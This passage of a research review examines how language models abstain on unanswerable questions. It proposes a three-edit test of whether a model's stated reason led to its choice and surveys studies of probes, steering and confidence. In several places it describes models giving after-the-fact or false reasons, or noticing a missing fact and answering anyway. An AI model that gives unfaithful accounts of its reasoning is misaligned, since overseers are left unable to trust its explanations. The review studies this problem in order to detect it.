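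Explanations also matter to the person who asked. The dog owner in Kirichenko and colleagues' example can act on "How much does she weigh?" but not on "I don't know". If the score is meant to reflect usefulness to that person, an abstention without a usable reason deserves less credit, even if the model had a sound reason for abstaining.

Joint accuracy (J) can also overstate the share of principled abstentions, so it is not a lower bound on that share. It counts a right reason whether or not the reason played any part in the choice. A model that abstains from habit may still give the right reason, as the stock reply about the missing speed does on 70 of the 100 items.

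## Testing whether the stated reason led to the choice

Grading a stated reason shows whether the reason is correct, but not whether it led to the choice. A model that tends to abstain whatever the question can still generate a correct reason afterwards.

Language models write text in order, so a reason written after the answer letter cannot have influenced it. Even when the reason comes first, the model may already favour one option and write reasoning that leads to it. Gourabathina and colleagues cite several studies in which written reasoning appeared to show how the model worked but may not have been accurate. Asking the model directly doesn't establish why it made its choice either. In Ling and colleagues' study, when models abstained on answerable items, they nearly always called the problem objectively unanswerable.

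### Three edits to the question

A tester can check a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. Suppose a model abstains on the speed-missing item and writes that the question gives no speed. The tester then runs three edited versions, each in a fresh conversation:

| Edit | Question | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the speed | A train leaves at 9:00 and travels 120 km at 60 km/h. When does it arrive? | 11:00 |
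| Supply an irrelevant fact | A train with six carriages leaves at 9:00 and travels 120 km. When does it arrive? | Abstains, because there is no speed |
| Supply the speed and remove the distance | A train leaves at 9:00 and travels at 60 km/h. When does it arrive? | Abstains, because there is no distance |

Each edit detects a different fault. A model that always abstains with the same stock reply fails when the tester supplies the speed. A model that abstains on short questions and then gives a fitting reason may pass that edit, because the added speed lengthens the question. Adding the six carriages also lengthens it, which would lead the model to pick a time when it should abstain. A model that abstains whenever the text lacks "km/h" passes both of those edits but fails the last one, which includes "km/h" but omits the distance.

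To combine these outcomes into a score, let T be the share of abstentions with the right reason that pass all three edits. J × T is the share of unanswerable items that pass on the choice, the reason and all three edits. For example, if a model abstains and gives the right reason on 68 of 100 unanswerable items, J is 0.68. If 51 of those 68 abstentions pass all three edits, T is 0.75 and J × T is 0.51. The pass rate for each edit should be reported alongside T, because the three failures have different causes.

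T also needs a chance level. A model that abstains at random half the time, then always gives a reason that fits its choice, passes all three edits 12.5% of the time. Repeated runs of the unedited item show how much the model's choice varies.

On the first edit, the tester should record separately whether the model stops abstaining and whether it gets the time right. A model that picks 10:30 may have abstained because the speed was missing, then divided wrongly once it was supplied. Some runs should supply 40 km/h instead, which changes the correct answer to 12:00. A model that still picks 11:00 is probably using a speed it assumed rather than the one supplied.

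Passing the edits is good evidence that the choice depended on the missing speed. It doesn't show that the written sentence affected the choice, because the missing speed could have caused both separately. Dependence on the missing speed matters most for judging whether an abstention was principled. To test whether the sentence also affected the choice, a tester would have to delete it from the reasoning before the model chooses and see whether the choice changes.

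Several studies contain parts of this test. Answer-deletion pairs change whether an item has a valid option, but they don't vary the cited reason. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) uses a closer match, a set of school mathematics problems. Each unanswerable problem is an ordinary one with a single variable removed, so the original serves as the version with the fact supplied. The pairs contain no counterpart to the six carriages or to the removed distance.

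### Models that notice the gap and answer anyway

A model can also notice that a fact is missing and still answer, as Gu and colleagues' trained model often did. Other studies look at what happens between noticing and answering.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used an LLM judge to mark the sentences in which reasoning models mentioned missing information. On unanswerable questions, the models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap. They then kept reasoning, and every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering. The models wrote free-form replies, and the prompt told them that information might be missing and that they should stop as soon as they could tell. An early mention might therefore be a routine check that the prompt encouraged. Counting such mentions on answerable questions would help to distinguish routine checks from recognition of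 a real gap.

The continued reasoning may not be what prevents abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with three different rewards, and abstention improved under all of them:

| Reward | Average reasoning length on unanswerable questions (tokens) | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,261 | – |
| Right outcome only | 1,170 | −0.02 |
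| Right outcome, less a penalty for reasoning after the gap is identified | 591 | −0.03 |
| Right outcome, less a penalty for length | 243 | −0.09 |

Rewarding only the outcome hardly shortened the models' reasoning, but they still learned to abstain more often. Reasoning at length after finding the gap is wasteful, but a model can still act on what it found.

Liu and colleagues separate two ways of failing on unanswerable mathematics problems. A model may invent the missing detail and answer, or it may go round in circles until it runs out of tokens. The second failure was the more common one, as these percentages show:

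| Model | Abstains | Answers | Runs out | Abstains after a warning and early stop | Abstains after an early stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 27.8 | 55.3 | 60.9 | 26.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 25.0 | 53.9 | 73.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 16.6 | 36.3 | 75.3 | 59.2 |

To see whether the failing models had noticed the defect, Liu and colleagues stopped them at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that ran out of tokens, the model gave a correct "I don't know" at one or more of these points. These answers are better evidence than the explanations they requested, because only the request for an explanation reveals that the problem is unanswerable. But with many stopping points, a model could give a correct "I don't know" by chance. A model that said it at random 5% of the time would do so at least once in 20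 stops on 64% of problems.

The study's title, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, claims more than these results support. In the failed cases, the models said "I don't know" at fewer stopping points, and with lower confidence, than in the cases where they went on to abstain. That could mean they noticed the defect and ignored it, or detected it only weakly.

The last two columns come from a method for increasing abstention. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, estimates how likely the problem is to be unanswerable while the model is reasoning. If the estimate is high enough, the system inserts a warning that information may be missing and makes the model finish early. With this method, the Llama model gave correct reasons on 53.2% of unanswerable problems, up from 14.4%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by only about one point. Most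 of the gain in abstention came from the warning. Since the warning mentions undefined operations and missing values, it may also have supplied part of the reason the model gave.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) measured how often models that watch video express doubt in their reasoning but not in their answer. The test has 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes with free-text answers. In each pair, one version shows the outcome, while in the other a wall hides it, the video stops too early, or the question makes no sense. The researchers examined about 100 made-up answers from each of several models. Nearly all of these answers described things that were not in the video. Among the models that reason before answering, 17–24% of the traces contained doubt that the final answer left out. The other traces showed no such doubt, so noticing a defect and then ignoring it was the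 less common failure in this test.

A prompt telling the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised H for every model. Pramono and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability was already there. The table gives H and F in percent, with d′ calculated from these averages:

| Model | H and F, ordinary prompt | d′ | H and F, with the instruction | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
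| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30 and 1.5 | 1.6 | 86 and 4.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18 and 0.7 | 1.5 | 64 and 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28 and 1.1 | 1.7 | 39 and 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 and 2.8 | 1.7 | 76 and 25.6 | 1.4 |

The two large closed models became much better at separating the two kinds of scene, which fits the researchers' view. The two small open models abstained more but separated the scenes less well, so the instruction seems mainly to have made these models more cautious.

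### Answer confidence and answerability

A model might also abstain because its confidence is low and then blame the question. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) examined whether low confidence could be a sign of a defective question. Wagner tested five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on questions from SelfAware, which mixes factual questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. The questions fell into three groups: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

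Wagner trained simple classifiers on answer confidence, taken from the probabilities of the words the model produced, and on the model's hidden states, its internal activity at the end of the prompt. For comparison, Wagner also asked the models directly and tried a classifier whose only input was the words of the question. The results are AUROC values, which give the probability that a score ranks a random item from one group above a random item from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

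| Signal | Right or wrong answer (SelfAware) | Answerable or not (SelfAware) | Sound or false premise (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Hidden states | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Asking whether the model can answer | – | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is sound | – | – | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question alone | – | 0.87 | 0.59 |

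Answer confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was right, but poorly whether the question could be answered. In Gemma 2 2B, average confidence in standardised units was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. A confidence threshold would therefore barely separate wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. On the train questions, a model that used one to decide when to abstain would be about as likely to abstain because the division was hard for it as because the speed was missing.

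In the hidden states, however, wrongly answered questions grouped with correctly answered ones, apart from unanswerable ones. Both answerable groups shared a training label, which could have forced this result, so Wagner retrained the classifier without any wrongly answered questions. It still separated the wrongly answered questions from the unanswerable ones (AUROC 0.97–0.98).

The unanswerable questions in SelfAware come from different sources than the answerable ones and use different vocabulary, so a classifier given only the words reached 0.87 without a language model. A classifier trained on hidden states could pick up the same differences, so the near-perfect scores on SelfAware don't show that the models had determined which questions were unanswerable.

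CREPE is a harder test in this respect. Its questions all come from one Reddit forum, and about a quarter rest on a false premise. A classifier given only the wording scored just 0.59 on CREPE, and the score from hidden states fell to about 0.7. A classifier trained on SelfAware still scored 0.65–0.70 on CREPE. The models' hidden states thus seem to carry some general information about defective questions, though much less than the SelfAware figures suggest.

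Wagner also tested whether a prompt could make Llama-3.1-8B challenge false premises. With an ordinary prompt, it challenged none of 120 false premises. When the prompt asked it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of 120 sound questions. For example, it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

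These false challenges show how easily a model reports a defect when asked for one. The objection about Neosporin could still be faithful if the model got the fact wrong and challenged the question for that reason. But a model that finds fault with sound and unsound questions equally often is probably responding to the request. Even when Llama explicitly challenged a false premise, its challenge matched the reference correction only 53% of the time, according to an automated check that may have missed some paraphrases.

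Llama was more selective when the hidden states were used to decide which questions got the new prompt, challenging 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of challenges aimed at a false premise rose from 56% to 75%, which is less than the rough tripling of precision that Wagner describes. The method also missed many false premises that the prompt alone had caught.

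Using separate thresholds for answerability and confidence can also improve decisions about when to abstain. Wagner capped the share of unanswerable questions answered at 15% and the share of wrong answers given at 50%. Under these limits, Llama-3.1-8B kept 75% (12) of its right answers with two thresholds and 31% (5) with a confidence threshold alone. The gap is large, but the test had only 16 right answers. The models are also small by current standards, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

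### Whether confidence causes abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested the link between confidence and abstention on 1,000 factual questions with four options. All the questions were answerable, so every abstention was false under a fixed key. The experiment had four phases:

| Phase | What the researchers did | Main result |
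|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measured confidence with no way to abstain | GPT-4o got 63.7% right |
| 2 | Added an option to abstain | GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, more often when its earlier confidence was low |
| 3 | Changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B | Abstention ranged from 66.5% to 7.0% |
| 4 | Told models to abstain below a stated confidence | GPT-4o's choices depended on both its confidence and the stated threshold |

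In Phase 2, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered GPT-4o's chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, of how easily Wikipedia searches found relevant text, or of the question's wording and topic. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B showed similar patterns.

GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence, but only loosely. Confidence left most of its choices unexplained, with a fit of only about 0.11 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Accuracy on the questions GPT-4o answered rose from 63.7% to just 69.1%. If its answers stayed the same between phases, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.90), so a strict confidence threshold that kept the same number of questions would probably have raised accuracy to around 90%.

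The Phase 2 prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and told the models to abstain if none was clearly correct. A model that cited this warning to explain why it abstained would have given a false reason, because low confidence was the better predictor of its choice. Kumaran and colleagues did not ask the models for reasons, so how often this would happen is unknown.

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They built the pattern by comparing 25 questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with 25 where the preference was weak. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Adding the pattern at full strength cut this to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26%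 to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a choice.

The steering shows that the pattern can control abstention. It is weaker evidence that Gemma abstains because of a judgement about its own knowledge. The researchers built the pattern from questions chosen by how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, so the pattern may represent that preference directly. The 67% figure has a similar problem, because the measured shift includes the probability of the abstention option, which is very close to the choice that the shift is supposed to explain.

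In Phase 4, GPT-4o was more cautious than instructed. At a stated threshold of 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80%. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. In Moon's experiments, too, wording could matter more than the threshold.

Confidence ratings that the models gave in words, in a separate prompt, also predicted abstention after the researchers controlled for the probability-based measure. The ratings were worse at predicting whether the answers were right. A model's reports about itself can therefore contain information about its choices that its answer probabilities lack, which is some reason to take its stated reasons seriously.

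### Whether different grounds share a mechanism

If a model had one general tendency to decline, it could abstain in the same way whether a question left out a necessary speed or asked about an unfamiliar fact, and the reason it gave would have to come from something other than that tendency. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* tests for shared patterns with pairs of questions that differ in a single phrase. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name, and adding "2006" makes it clear. Other pairs swap a real novel for an invented one, or a harmless request for a harmful one.

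To get an abstention pattern for each ground, the study averaged the model's internal activity over each side of 64 such pairs and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the pattern for one ground also changed how often Qwen3-4B abstained on the others, while random patterns had no effect. Patterns built from unmatched sets of questions worked less well, presumably because they also captured differences unrelated to abstaining.

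Pramono and colleagues also found partial sharing in their video models. Steering Qwen3-VL 8B with patterns learned from scenes with a hidden outcome, or from questions about details that the video could not show, raised abstention on answerable videos of another kind to 75% on average. With patterns from the set with videos that stopped too early, abstention reached only 15%. Without the prompt's instruction about saying "I don't know", the same kind of steering made the model abstain on at most 1% of answerable videos.

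Partial sharing could mean that separate checks for a missing speed and an unknown fact feed a common tendency to decline. The model could then still report which check caused its choice. Alternatively, the model could have one general sense of doubt and find a reason for it afterwards. We can't tell from the two studies which explanation is right, because their judges counted abstentions and did not grade the reasons.

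To help test whether a model's stated reason led to its choice, a tester could steer the model into abstaining on the speed-stated item, which has no defect, and read its explanation. If the model wrote that the speed was missing, or invented some other defect, its stated reasons would be unreliable whenever something else had caused the choice.

### Limits of internal evidence

Internal measurements can reveal a distinction that doesn't appear in a model's answers. In Qwen3-VL 8B, probes separated answerable from unanswerable scenes even when the model had made up an answer for every unanswerable scene included. But when probes trained on one set of scenes were tested on another, AUROC over all scenes ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers picked the best layer for each pair of training and test sets after seeing the results.

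A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the defect, as the word-only classifier did on SelfAware. Liu and colleagues' probe, which was right more than 80% of the time for most models by the end of the reasoning, was trained on artificially altered problems, so it may partly detect traces of the alteration. A probe that does detect the missing speed shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it when choosing. Steering at high strength shows what effect a pattern can have, which may differ from its effect in ordinary use.

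Gourabathina and colleagues' method needs only the written reasoning. It has a model reconstruct the question from that reasoning and compares the result with the original. If the answering model had assumed a speed of 60 km/h, the reconstructed question would probably include it. Abstaining when the two questions didn't match gave better decisions than five other methods in 33 of 36 settings. But the method can miss an assumption that affected the answer and doesn't appear in the reasoning.

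Outsiders cannot use probes or steering on most leading models, because the companies do not release the models' internal activity. Pramono and colleagues could test GPT-5 and Gemini only through their answers. Kumaran and colleagues could obtain GPT-4o's answer probabilities, but had to use Gemma for steering. Outsiders can still test closed models with the three edits to the train question, because this requires only the model's choice and its stated reason.
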